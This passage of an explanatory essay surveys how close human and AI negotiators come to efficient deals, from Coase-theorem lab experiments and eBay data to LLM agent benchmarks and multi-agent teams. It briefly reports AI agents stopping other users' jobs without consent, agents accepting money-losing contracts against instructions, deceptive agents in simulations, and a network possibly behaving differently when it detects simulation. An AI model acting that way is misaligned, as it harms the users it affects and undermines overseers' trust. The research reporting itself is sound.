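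Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the results to simulate a population in which the more successful types of agent became more common. In the coin game, the agents that pursued only payoffs took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. So the outcome depended on the starting mix of agents, even though every agent used the same model and could read its opponents' code.

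*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses language models to interpret other agents' programs, and extends the approach to a foraging task. Language models may still struggle with more elaborate forms of cooperation. The Center on Long-Term Risk has found informally that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background.

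### What neural networks lack

In these experiments, each agent's strategy was readable because it was a short Python program. The language model that wrote the program could not be read this way, because its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and an observer who reads them learns little about how the model will negotiate.

Of the three ways to recognise a cooperative program, checking for identical code is the easiest to apply to neural networks. Two copies of a model could confirm that their weights match, but they would also have to compare their instructions and everything else that affects their choices. Different models could not use this method. Proof-based cooperation would require a proof of how a large network will behave, which nobody can currently provide for anything as open-ended as a negotiation. Simulation needs only a copy of the other network, but handing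 one over would expose its owner's secrets and let the other side rehearse the negotiation. A network might also behave differently if it detected that it was being simulated.

Even a perfectly readable network could make a binding commitment only if the other side knew that it was actually in charge and that its owner couldn't retrain or overrule it after the deal. The two sides could meet this requirement by jointly building a successor, but they would still have to understand the successor.

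A more practical approach is for opaque agents to commit through simple programs. Two networks could negotiate a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that anyone can inspect, and put the money at stake under its control. Each could then verify what the contract would do without understanding the other network. But the contract can enforce only what it controls and act only on facts it can check. For example, it could hold a buyer's deposit and release it on delivery, but it couldn't reveal to the seller how much the buyer would have been willing to pay.

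## How close do people come, and do more intelligent people come closer?

People can sign contracts, but they can't read each other's minds the way programs can read each other's code. To measure how close people come to the Pareto frontier, a researcher has to know what every possible deal is worth to both sides. This is easiest in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides how much each deal pays each side.

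### Choosing from a short list

In 1982, Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer published a test of the Coase theorem, which predicts an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights. Pairs of students chose one option from a list like this:

| Option | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $12 | $12 |
| 1 | $4 | $10 | $14 |
| 2 | $6 | $6 | $12 |
| 3 | $8 | $4 | $12 |
| 4 | $9 | $2 | $11 |
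| 5 | $10 | $1 | $11 |
| 6 | $11 | $0 | $11 |

A coin toss made one student the controller, who could choose an option without the other's consent. But the two sat in a room together and could sign an agreement to divide the money differently, and the experimenters carried out any agreement they signed.

If A is the controller, A can take $11 by choosing option 6. Option 1 pays A only $4 and B $10, but B could give A $8 of that. A would then have $12 and B $2, so both would do better than under option 6. Pairs should therefore choose option 1 whoever is in control. McAdams (1998) reports in a review of experiments on law and economics that 23 of 24 pairs did. When each student saw only their own payoffs, 19 of 20 pairs still found the option with the largest total.

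Without payments between the students, every option on the list is Pareto-optimal, because moving to any other option costs one of them money. Harrison and McKee ran a similar experiment in 1985 and banned payments in one version, where none of the 12 decisions produced the largest total. When they allowed payments, 15 of 17 pairs with a single controller reached the largest total, and so did 33 of 34 pairs in which both students had to agree.

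The students divided the money less selfishly than theory predicts. If the controller, A, can take $11 alone and the pair can share $14 by agreeing, Nash's solution splits the extra $3 equally, giving A $12.50 and B $1.50. But more than half of Hoffman and Spitzer's 114 bargains ended within a dollar of an equal split, and many controllers accepted less than they could have taken alone. In a later experiment, 61 percent of bargains were nearly equal when the experimenters said nothing about who deserved control. This fell to 32 percent when controllers had won a game and the experimenters told them they had earned the role.

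We cannot tell from these splits whether a pair has a fixed objective. Because the students could pay each other, every dollar A gained cost B a dollar, so every division of the $14 maximises the equally weighted sum of their payoffs.

Bargaining also worked when the harm was physical. In 1987, Hoffman, Spitzer and Don Coursey offered pairs two options. Both paid A $10, but one also paid B $20 and required A to hold a very bitter liquid in the mouth for 20 seconds. People in a separate experiment had valued avoiding the taste at about $4, so the $20 was more than enough to compensate A. B chose the option with the liquid in all 22 cases where B was in control, and A chose it in 16 of the 18 where A was.

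Results were worse when three people bargained with private payoffs and two of them shared control, with only 9 of 15 groups reaching the largest total. But Hoffman and Spitzer (1986), in *Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups*, studied groups of up to 20 and found that 93 percent of 445 decisions were efficient. For groups of ten and twenty, the figure was 98 percent. These groups faced a milder version of Mailath and Postlewaite's problem because only the controllers, rather than every member, had to consent.

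Requiring everyone's consent slows agreement. In the experiments in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, group members proposed ways to divide a sum and voted on them. First proposals failed more often in larger groups and under a unanimity rule, which led to costly delays.

Backstrom, Eckel and colleagues (2023), in *Behind the Screens*, repeated the two-person experiment with 192 students, who each made ten decisions with full information. Half bargained face to face and half by typing in a chat window. Face to face, 90 percent of bargains were efficient, compared with 67 percent in the chat.

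Controllers in the chat often rejected proposals and took the option that paid them most. Some of those proposals gave them less than they could take alone, so it made sense to refuse those. But the controllers could have asked for more, since the efficient option always left enough money to make both students better off.

Practice helped a good deal. In one face-to-face version, only 15 of the first 24 bargains were efficient, compared with 21 of 22 in Hoffman and Spitzer's original. In the later rounds, nearly all face-to-face bargains were efficient, while the share of efficient bargains made by chat levelled off at about 80 percent.

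All these experiments made bargaining unusually easy. As McAdams points out, the experimenters brought the parties together and told them they could make a deal. Someone who lives next to a noisy kennel may never think of offering the owner money to keep it quieter. The experimenters also enforced the agreements. Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, varied how well players could commit themselves, and found that only large improvements in commitment raised the total surplus significantly. People cooperated more than the model predicted when commitment was weak, and less when it was strong.

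### Deals with several issues

The students in Hoffman and Spitzer's experiment could find the best option by adding the two numbers in each row. Most negotiators have to learn what the other side cares about, and they do much worse.

In 1988, Stewart Schwab had students negotiate a labour contract covering wages, vacation days, noise and the company's right to move work to another plant. Each side had a sheet showing how many points each term was worth to it, and could describe the sheet to the other side but not show it. The points counted towards the students' grades. Only 20 percent of the 108 contracts captured every possible gain. All 108 included the efficient noise reduction, but only 65 percent had the efficient term on moving work and 31 percent had enough vacation days.

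These figures exaggerate how much the students lost, because a contract with one vacation day too few counts as a failure even if it earns nearly all the available points. The students might also have tried harder for cash. But the difference from the short-list results is still large, and later research suggests a reason for it.

*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found that most negotiators first expect the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. This can lead to a fixed-sum error, in which a negotiator assumes that the other side cares most about the same issues. For example, if A assumes that B also cares more about the machine than the storeroom, A sees nothing to trade, and they may settle for the even split.

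In an incompatibility error, a negotiator assumes that the two sides want opposite things when they want the same thing. An employee who wants more training may ask for little because she expects the company to object, when the company also wants its staff to have more training. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) describes a simulation by Leigh Thompson in which both sides wanted the same thing on two of the eight issues. Thirty-nine percent of pairs missed the outcome both sides preferred on at least one of those two issues. Some negotiators who did agree on the shared preference thought they had beaten the other side.

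Lose-lose agreements are clearer evidence of waste than imperfect trades between issues, because both sides could have gained without either giving anything up. In *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, Thompson and Hrebec (1996) reviewed 32 experiments and found such agreements throughout. People sometimes settled for the worse outcome even when they knew their interests were compatible, so misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation.

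Thompson and Hastie found that negotiators did most of their learning in the first few minutes, and that those who understood the other side's interests early earned more than those who understood them later. But having a stake in the outcome seems to make compatible interests harder to notice. In *They saw a negotiation*, neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to notice them. Greater involvement made observers who favoured one side less accurate and neutral observers more accurate.

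The source of a proposal can also affect how people judge it. Bazerman reports a 1990 study in which Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked Americans about a plan to reduce nuclear arms. When the interviewer attributed the plan to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 56 percent thought it strongly favoured the Soviet Union, but only 27 percent thought it favoured the Soviet side when the interviewer implied that it came from President Reagan. A negotiator who reacts like this may reject a good deal because the other side suggested it.

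One remedy is what the decision theorist Howard Raiffa called a post-settlement settlement. After the parties sign a deal, they hire someone to look for a better one. Either party can insist on keeping the original, which becomes the new disagreement point, so neither can lose from the search. However, negotiators who expect this second stage might bargain differently in the first.

People also reach better agreements when they discuss several issues together. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2024), people bargained over both the price and which issues the deal should cover, without full information about what each issue was worth. They often traded the efficient set of issues, but good agreements depended heavily on being able to make offers on bundles of issues. This is also why A and B did badly when they bargained over the machine in spring and the storeroom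 in autumn.

Negotiators in successful pairs in this experiment developed a habit of meeting the other side's latest demand halfway. Extra information made agreement more likely when there was little to gain from a deal, but when there was a lot to gain, it could lead people to take greater risks and disagree about what was fair.

### When both sides see the same facts

Two sides with the same information can also fail to agree if each interprets it in its own favour. In a 1993 experiment that McAdams describes, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students 27 pages of testimony from a real accident case. One student in each pair represented the plaintiff and the other the defendant. If they failed to settle within half an hour, they paid legal costs and a judge's earlier decision determined the outcome.

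Both students knew they had read the same material, but on average, plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher than defendants did. The judge's actual figure was $30,560. Their ideas of a fair settlement were even further apart, by $17,709, and this gap predicted whether they would settle slightly better than the gap in predicted awards did.

In a second experiment, some students learned which side they were on only after they had read the testimony. Of these pairs, 94 percent settled, compared with 72 percent of pairs who had known their roles from the start. Both groups read the same evidence, so the difference came from reading it with a side to defend. The students were in graduate programmes in business, law and public policy, so they could almost certainly follow the argument.

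People also make the opposite mistake of agreeing when they would do better to walk away. In experiments reported in *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion*, people chose an option that was worse for them more often when it was labelled "Agreement" instead of "Option A". In a face-to-face negotiation, a substantial proportion accepted a deal worse than their best alternative. The share of negotiations that end in a deal is therefore a poor measure of how many succeed.

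### How talking beats the theory

People sometimes do better than self-interested traders could in theory. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) studied buyers and sellers who didn't know each other's values. When they could communicate before making offers, they captured more of the possible gains than is possible in any equilibrium, especially if they spoke face to face.

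This seems to contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which limits traders to 84 percent of the gains, however much they talk, when costs and values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. But Valley and colleagues found that many pairs settled on a single price that reflected both of their valuations. A seller with a cost of 0.4 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 could tell each other these figures and both name a price of 0.5. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, in *Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining*, also study how revealing information and responding in kind helps people outperform the economic prediction.

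Such honesty isn't an equilibrium, because each party could gain by lying. Suppose every seller states their true cost, and the parties trade halfway between the stated cost and the stated value whenever the stated value is higher. An honest buyer with a value of 0.6 gains 0.09 on average. If this buyer claimed a value of 0.4 instead, they would miss some worthwhile trades but pay less in the others, and their average gain would rise to 0.12.

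The same calculation for all buyers shows that each does best to claim two thirds of their true value:

| | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.083 | 0.083 | 100% |
| Only the buyer lies | 0.111 | 0.037 | 89% |
| Both bargain strategically, in the best equilibrium | 0.070 | 0.070 | 84% |

The theorem's limit applies when people take every opportunity to gain by misleading each other. Real people do better than this limit because many of them don't. They may dislike lying, feel that they owe honesty to someone who has been honest with them, or not work out how much they would gain by lying. In the last case, better reasoning would make the outcome worse. A buyer who became cleverer but no more honest would be more likely to notice the extra 0.03, and if sellers did the same, both sides would end up with less.

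### Used cars and eBay

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't directly observe what a deal is worth to each side. The economist Bradley Larsen found a way to estimate this for American wholesale auctions, where dealers buy used cars. The seller of each car sets a secret minimum price. If the bidding stops below it, the seller and the highest bidder can bargain by making offers in turn. Larsen's 2021 paper uses records of about 270,000 such cases.

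Dealers at the auction tend to keep bidding until the price reaches what the car is worth to them, so the distribution of auction prices helps to show how buyers' values are distributed. Sellers' responses only set limits on what their values could be. A seller who accepts $9,000 must value the car at $9,000 or less, and one who walks away from that price must value it at more.

Suppose that of 100 sellers offered $9,000, 40 accept, 35 walk away and 25 make a counteroffer. Then at least 40 of them value the car at $9,000 or less, and at most 65 do, because the 25 who made counteroffers might also have been willing to accept. The method therefore gives a range, which is wider when more sellers make counteroffers.

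Larsen estimated that in more than half of the failed negotiations, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. The losses came to between about an eighth and a quarter of all possible gains. Some loss was unavoidable, since neither side knew the other's value. But these were professional traders, so the inexperience that held back students in their first few rounds can't explain their failures.

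Joachim Freyberger and Larsen applied similar reasoning to eBay, where buyers can make offers on some listings and sellers can reply with counteroffers. No auction reveals the buyers' values, so they had to infer both sides' values from the haggling. Their least restrictive assumption is that people accept a price only if they prefer it to walking away, and walk away only if they don't. This gives wide ranges for the estimates, which narrow if one also assumes, for example, that buyers who value an item more don't make lower offers.

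For the median product, Freyberger and Larsen estimated that more than a third of negotiations in which the buyer valued the item more than the seller did still ended without a deal. This is worse than most laboratory results for bargaining over a single price, but eBay users have little at stake in one item and can stop replying without penalty. The total loss may also be small if most of the failed negotiations are ones where the buyer valued the item only a little more than the seller did.

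### Does intelligence help?

For a long time, psychologists doubted that individual differences had much effect on negotiations. In *Negotiation behavior and outcomes*, Thompson (1990) reviewed the research and concluded that personality and other individual differences seemed to play a minimal role, but also noted that participants were often very similar, which could hide an effect.

In a 2013 meta-analysis, Sudeep Sharma, William Bottom and Hillary Elfenbein challenged this view. They found that cognitive ability did help predict how negotiations turned out, as did emotional intelligence and some personality traits.

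A negotiator can create value by finding a deal that is better for both sides, as A and B do when they move from (20, 20) to (30, 30), or claim value, as A does by moving the deal from (30, 30) to (35, 15). If clever people only claimed more, pairs of equally clever people would come no closer to the frontier than anyone else. An effect of intelligence on joint gains is therefore stronger evidence that it brings people closer to the frontier than an effect on one person's earnings. In 1998, Bruce Barry and Raymond Friedman found that pairs with higher cognitive ability reached better joint results in a negotiation over several issues.

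A plausible reason is that creating value requires negotiators to track several issues, infer the other side's priorities from its offers, and compare many packages. Dividing a single sum requires much less calculation, and may depend more on patience or on who has the better alternative.

Intelligence may also help people sustain cooperation that nobody enforces. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) tested people's abstract reasoning and sorted them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups. Pairs within each group then played games such as the prisoner's dilemma for an unpredictable number of rounds. The two types of group cooperated about equally often at first. Cooperation then rose to a high level in the higher-scoring groups and became much more common there than in the lower-scoring ones.

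Intelligence made a large difference in games where people had to give up an immediate gain to avoid a larger loss later. For example, suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma in which they earn 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If each round has a 75 percent chance of being followed by another, three more rounds will follow on average. A player who defects first then gains 1 extra now, but loses 3 later on average if this ends cooperation for good. Intelligence mattered much less in games without this trade-off, where people mainly had to coordinate. It also made no clear difference in the prisoner's dilemma when another round was less likely, which suggests that the more intelligent players were responding to incentives and weren't simply kinder.

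Small differences in how people responded to a partner's past moves accumulated over many rounds. In a follow-up study, Proto and colleagues traced part of the effect to errors, because people with lower scores more often departed from the strategy they seemed to be following. If two players use tit for tat and one defects by mistake, they will then take turns defecting. With the same payoffs, each averages 2.5 per round instead of 3 until one of them responds to a defection by cooperating.

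### Beyond the human range

All these studies compare people with other people, so they can't show what would happen among agents far more able than any of them. Pairs who choose from seven options already succeed more than 90 percent of the time, so greater ability could improve their results only slightly. There may be much more room for improvement when there are too many possible deals for people to search, but these experiments don't show how much of that improvement greater intelligence would bring.

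The effect might also change direction. More able agents should make fewer fixed-sum errors and fewer slips in repeated games. But they might also be better at finding profitable lies, and so lose some of the gains that people get from talking honestly. Studies of people can't separate these effects well, because even the most intelligent participants grew up with human norms about lying and equal shares. The controllers who gave up several dollars for an equal split may have been following such a norm, and agents without it would have to settle the division in some other way.

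Proto and colleagues also matched people mainly with others of similar ability. If one party is far more able, it may find better deals for both sides and then keep nearly all of the gain. A less able party that expects this has a reason to hide its priorities or refuse to negotiate, so the more able party may never get to use its skill.

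## How close do AI negotiators come, and does greater capability help?

AI agents could look for deals that people never think of and complete them without supervision. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), the policy researcher Séb Krier argues that agents could make bargaining cheap enough for people to strike many deals that now aren't worth the trouble. Shahidi and co-authors make a similar prediction in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), because agents can search for partners, negotiate and draw up contracts at very little cost. The Coase theorem predicts efficient deals when bargaining costs nothing, so if these writers are right, AI should bring people much closer to the Pareto frontier.

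Making bargaining easier helps only if the agents find good deals. Researchers have begun to test whether they do, using LLM agents, which are large language models set up to act on someone's behalf. As in laboratory studies of people, the experimenters usually decide what each outcome is worth.

### A supply contract

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. They must agree on how many units to deliver and a total payment. Demand averages either 80 units or 40, and only the buyer knows which. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and get nothing if they don't agree.

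The following results come from 2,160 of these negotiations, in which each model faced a copy of itself.

| | Flagship models | Mid-tier models | Baseline models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 100% | 99.9% | 96.8% |
| Share of the best possible surplus | 98.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% |
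| Average number of rounds | 3.25 | 2.93 | 2.75 |
| Share of the surplus after counting delay | 65.3% | 68.0% | 65.4% |
| Contracts that lost money for one side | 0.0% | 0.6% | 19.2% |

Overall, the agents reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the best possible surplus, before accounting for delay. But they took almost 3 rounds on average, while fully rational players would have needed 1.25.

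Liang and Xu told the agents how much each side's earnings would shrink with every round. At the mildest rate, a deal in the third round was worth 81 percent of the same deal in the first, and at the harshest only 16 percent. The agents lost 21 to 34 percent of the best possible surplus to delay, depending on how patient the two sides were. This eliminated the advantage of the flagship models, which took the longest to reach a deal.

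The size of this loss depends on the rates that Liang and Xu chose, and they describe it as a stress test. Two models can exchange offers in seconds, so their owners would lose almost nothing from a few extra rounds unless a manager had to approve each offer. A rational seller would open with an offer that only a buyer with high demand would accept, and so learn which kind of buyer it faced. The models that opened as sellers instead proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the two levels of demand, and then used the extra rounds to search for the right quantity.

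The loss-making contracts are more worrying, because every agent had instructions to refuse them. GPT-4o-mini agreed to such a contract in 36 percent of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20 percent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash in only 3 percent. Of the three, only Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason at length before it answers. That ability may matter more than a model's general rank, although the other two models are also the oldest in the study. Buyers made most of the mistakes by overestimating what they would earn from the goods.

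### Contracts with several terms

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, got much worse results from mostly newer models. Their benchmark, AgenticPay, has 160 tasks in which agents buy goods, order food, hail rides and rent apartments. Each contract covers a price and several other terms, such as lease length or delivery speed. Each agent knows what every term is worth to its own side, but not to the other.

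The agents almost always reached an agreement, and ran out of time in at most 8.2 percent of tasks. But their contracts captured only 57 to 67 percent of the best possible surplus on average, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within five percentage points of the frontier most often, but in only 21.2 percent of its agreements, compared with 14.5 percent for GPT-5.4.

The averages fall to between 29 and 54 percent if failed talks and contracts that left one side with a loss count as zero. Few talks ran out of time, so loss-making contracts probably account for most of this drop. If so, strong models still agree to losing deals when they have to add up the value of several terms, a mistake that Liang and Xu saw almost only in weak models.

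The two studies' results differ partly because their agents had different information. Liang and Xu disclosed both sides' payoff formulas and hid only the level of demand, which could take two values. The agents also knew that a profitable deal existed. In AgenticPay, agents had to infer the other side's values from its messages and offers, and both sides were told to keep their own values confidential.

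The number of terms that affect the total surplus also matters. In the supply contract, only the quantity affects it, because the payment just moves money from one side to the other. An AgenticPay contract has several such terms, and the agents have to get all of them right to reach the frontier.

Missing the best terms also loses less surplus in the supply contract than in AgenticPay. When demand averages 80 units, the best order is 80, but a calculation from Liang and Xu's figures shows that an order of 70 still captures about 95 percent of the maximum surplus, because the last ten units would often have gone unsold. In AgenticPay, the best value of a term such as the length of a lease is always at one end of the permitted range, so meeting in the middle gives up much of the potential gain. Suppose each extra month is worth 30 dollars to the landlord and costs the tenant 10. If the lease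 can run from 6 to 24 months, a 24-month lease produces 360 dollars more surplus than a 6-month one, while a 15-month compromise produces only 180 dollars more.

AgenticPay's main score makes the agents look even worse because it combines efficiency with fairness. It depends mostly on the product of the two sides' gains, as in Nash's solution. An efficient contract that divides the gains 90 to 10 therefore scores the same as one that wastes 40 percent of the surplus and divides the rest equally. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3 out of 100, but its agreements captured about 67 percent of the surplus.

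### Finding the trade

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two small open models on a problem much like the one with the machine and the storeroom. Two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. One values the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other does the reverse. If each takes all of the good it prefers, the total value is 400. An even split of both goods gives 300, or 75 percent of the maximum.

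Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout each played 30 times in free conversation. When they reached a deal, they averaged 75 and 76 percent of the maximum, respectively, about what an even split would have given them. Like many people, they seem to have failed to identify that the other side had a different top priority.

Albayaydh and Zhao then required the agents to make offers and acceptances in a fixed format. Llama 4 Scout's average rose to about 84 percent, but Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. Adding a program that checked every message against the rules made both models' results more consistent without raising the averages much. A fixed format can prevent misunderstandings about what was agreed, but agents still have to work out what the other side wants.

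More planning may not be enough either. AgenticPay's agents write a private note before each message, guessing the other side's limit and strategy. On a sample of 32 tasks, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B scored 20.3 without these notes and 24.5 with them. When Liu and colleagues replaced the notes with a more elaborate simulation of the opponent, the score rose only to 25.9. They explain that a search through possible offers is limited by how well the model guesses what the opponent wants.

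The right rules can make such guesses unnecessary. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so no bidder can gain by lying. One bidder valued the item at 90, and its rivals valued it at 65 and 40. In the role of the top bidder, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials and Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one, but the bidder who valued the item most won every time. Llama 3.1 8B's bids ranged from 75 to 100, and any bid above 65 would have beaten honest rivals.

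### Haggling over a price

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, studied the problem behind Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, in which neither the buyer nor the seller knows the other's limit. Five models from 2025 took part in 15,000 negotiations. In a third of these, the seller's cost was higher than the buyer's value, so the agents should have walked away.

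When a worthwhile trade existed, the models closed a deal 86 to 98 percent of the time as buyers and 92 to 96 percent as sellers. People on eBay miss more than a third of such trades for the median product, but the models had an easier task than many eBay users. For items taken from the classified-advertising site Craigslist, the sampling rules imply that the buyer's limit averaged nearly twice the seller's in cases where a trade was worthwhile. The theorem rules out perfect efficiency, but two hard bargainers can usually still find a price that suits both when the gap is this wide.

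OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got the largest share of the surplus as both buyer and seller, and it closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at three times its cost on average, compared with about twice for the other models, and then conceded quickly. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, but it got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

However, a stronger negotiator can also bring about deals that should not happen. When no worthwhile trade existed, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5 percent of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5 percent. Copies of o3 never made this mistake with each other.

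Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models to negotiate. Imitating a stronger model's negotiations roughly doubled their share of the surplus, but they closed fewer deals. Further training by trial and error against GPT-4.1 restored their deal rate, but they lost some of the extra share. The reward in this stage did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance. How close agents come to the frontier therefore depends on both what their developers reward and how capable they are.

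### Markets run by agents

AgenticPay's agents did worse in larger markets, although in theory adding buyers and sellers should bring a market closer to efficiency. The average score fell from 36.4 with one buyer and one seller to 30.7 with more, and the two open models' scores fell most. Part of the fall may come from the scoring. In a market, Liu and colleagues compare each contract with the best one that any buyer and seller could have made, so an agent can lose points for a perfect contract with the wrong partner. Those lost points are still relevant to efficiency, because a market also has to match buyers and sellers well.

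Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a market with real goods. Sixty-nine of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and their agents traded for them without checking back. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees were generally satisfied, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic did not measure the gains from these trades, so the experiment can't show how close the market came to the frontier. It does suggest that agents are limited by how little they know about what their owners want, which other experiments can't reveal because they give agents exact values. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its owner the same snowboard the owner already had. Even if two agents negotiated flawlessly, their deal could be Pareto-optimal by their instructions while both owners would prefer a different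 one.

### Who gets the gains

Anthropic also ran copies of the market in which it randomly assigned each person an agent that used either Claude Opus 4.5, then its most powerful model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, when the median price was $12. The people with weaker agents did not notice, and on a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Opus users also completed about two more deals each, but some of these may have replaced deals that Haiku users would have made.

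Capability had a similar effect when Liang and Xu had two OpenAI models negotiate with each other. GPT-5.2 took about 65 percent of the surplus as the seller and 52 percent as the buyer against GPT-5-mini. But this pattern did not hold between models from different companies. Against other flagship models, Qwen3-Max kept only 27 percent of the surplus as a seller, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 percent. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself, the buyer got 91 percent. These models had the same instructions and were similarly able to find efficient contracts, so the different splits are probably due to how their developers trained them.

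The patience written into the instructions affected the split most. The more patient side got more, as Rubinstein's model predicts, but the splits were closer to equal than the model predicted. Buyers got 40 percent where the model predicted 13 percent, and 71 percent where it predicted 91 percent.

This gives owners a reason to misstate how patient they are. Liang and Xu found that when delay was moderately costly to a seller, seven of the nine models earned more on average if the instructions exaggerated the seller's patience, but did not test cases where both owners choose their instructions strategically. If both exaggerated, each agent would face a more stubborn opponent, and some of the advantage would disappear.

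Other instructions matter too, at least for some models. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) describe a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents met in more than 120,000 negotiations, and Liang and Xu report that the competition eventually covered 182,812. Agents with warm instructions reached more deals, and so created more value overall. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents created no more value than cold ones and claimed less of it. Warmth seems to have prevented breakdowns without helping the agents find better trades.

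In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for higher asking prices. That market was far smaller, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect. Contestants competing for prizes also probably wrote more careful instructions than employees selling their belongings.

None of these differences shows that the agents lacked a fixed group objective, because when the two sides can pay each other, every division of the largest surplus maximizes the equally weighted sum of their payoffs. Negotiations without such payments are a harder test of whether agents share a fixed objective.

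### One agent each, or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent that served all the users. The single agent resembles a merger, so the comparison gives some idea of what agents lose by staying separate.

In one of Paliskara and colleagues' four environments, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for using AI models, which was too small for all their jobs. Each researcher's agent knew how important that researcher's jobs were. The agents could not pay each other, and nobody gave them a common goal. Each group's score was the value of the work it completed, as a share of the value the best possible plan would have produced.

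| | One agent for everyone | One agent each, able to talk | One agent each, unable to talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

The more capable model did better in every arrangement, but its teams still achieved less than half of what it achieved alone. The single agent also fell well short of the best plan, so merging the agents into one would not have put these users on the Pareto frontier.

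A team can score low and still be on the Pareto frontier, because the score gives more weight to important jobs. A team that spent its whole budget on minor jobs could score badly even if no change could help one user without hurting another. But much of the loss looks like waste. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 percent. Unfinished work helped nobody, and larger teams scored worse when they spent more of the budget on it.

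GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had a higher group total. A group can thus move towards the best total in a way that bargaining would not allow, since the users whose jobs were stopped or cut back got nothing in return.

In a second environment, agents for urgent patients had to find places in a full clinic calendar and rebook anyone they displaced. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents succeeded in 57 percent of cases, compared with 93 percent for a single agent. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the teams succeeded in 93 percent of cases and the single agent in 97 percent. So for this model, the single agent did better mostly because it had all the information in one place. Opus 5's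 teams did worse than its single agent in both conditions. In 80 percent of the several-call cases where Opus 5's teams failed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, but none booked the patient in time.

Teams also failed because agents acted before reading their messages. In a third environment, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request or already had it, but it had the request in view when ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with a rule that blocked orders until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request 73 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent in reruns without the rule.

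*Groups of AI agents underuse resources* describes a different kind of waste.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that the agents left capacity idle even after they had evidence that it had increased.

Fairly simple changes closed much of the gap between teams and single agents. In the budget environment, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead instructed to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight users then did better than the single agent, though the largest teams did not. Even a lead that could only give advice helped. Advice would probably have done little if the agents had been holding out for their own users, so they seem to have lacked a procedure more than a willingness to compromise. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking raised the success rate of Opus 5's teams from 71 to 95 percent, above the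 single agent's 84 percent.

### Does reasoning make models more cooperative?

Sometimes a group does well only if its members pass up chances to gain individually. Economists study this with public-goods games. Suppose four players have 100 points each, and each can either keep them or put them in a pot that the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A player who contributes gets back only 50 points from their own contribution, but if everyone contributes, each ends up with 200.

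*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96 percent of the time in a one-round game of this kind, while the reasoning model o1 contributed only 20 percent of the time. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita et al., 2025) used a repeated game in which players could punish those who didn't contribute. Reasoning models such as o1 still tended to free-ride, while some non-reasoning models kept cooperating at a high level.

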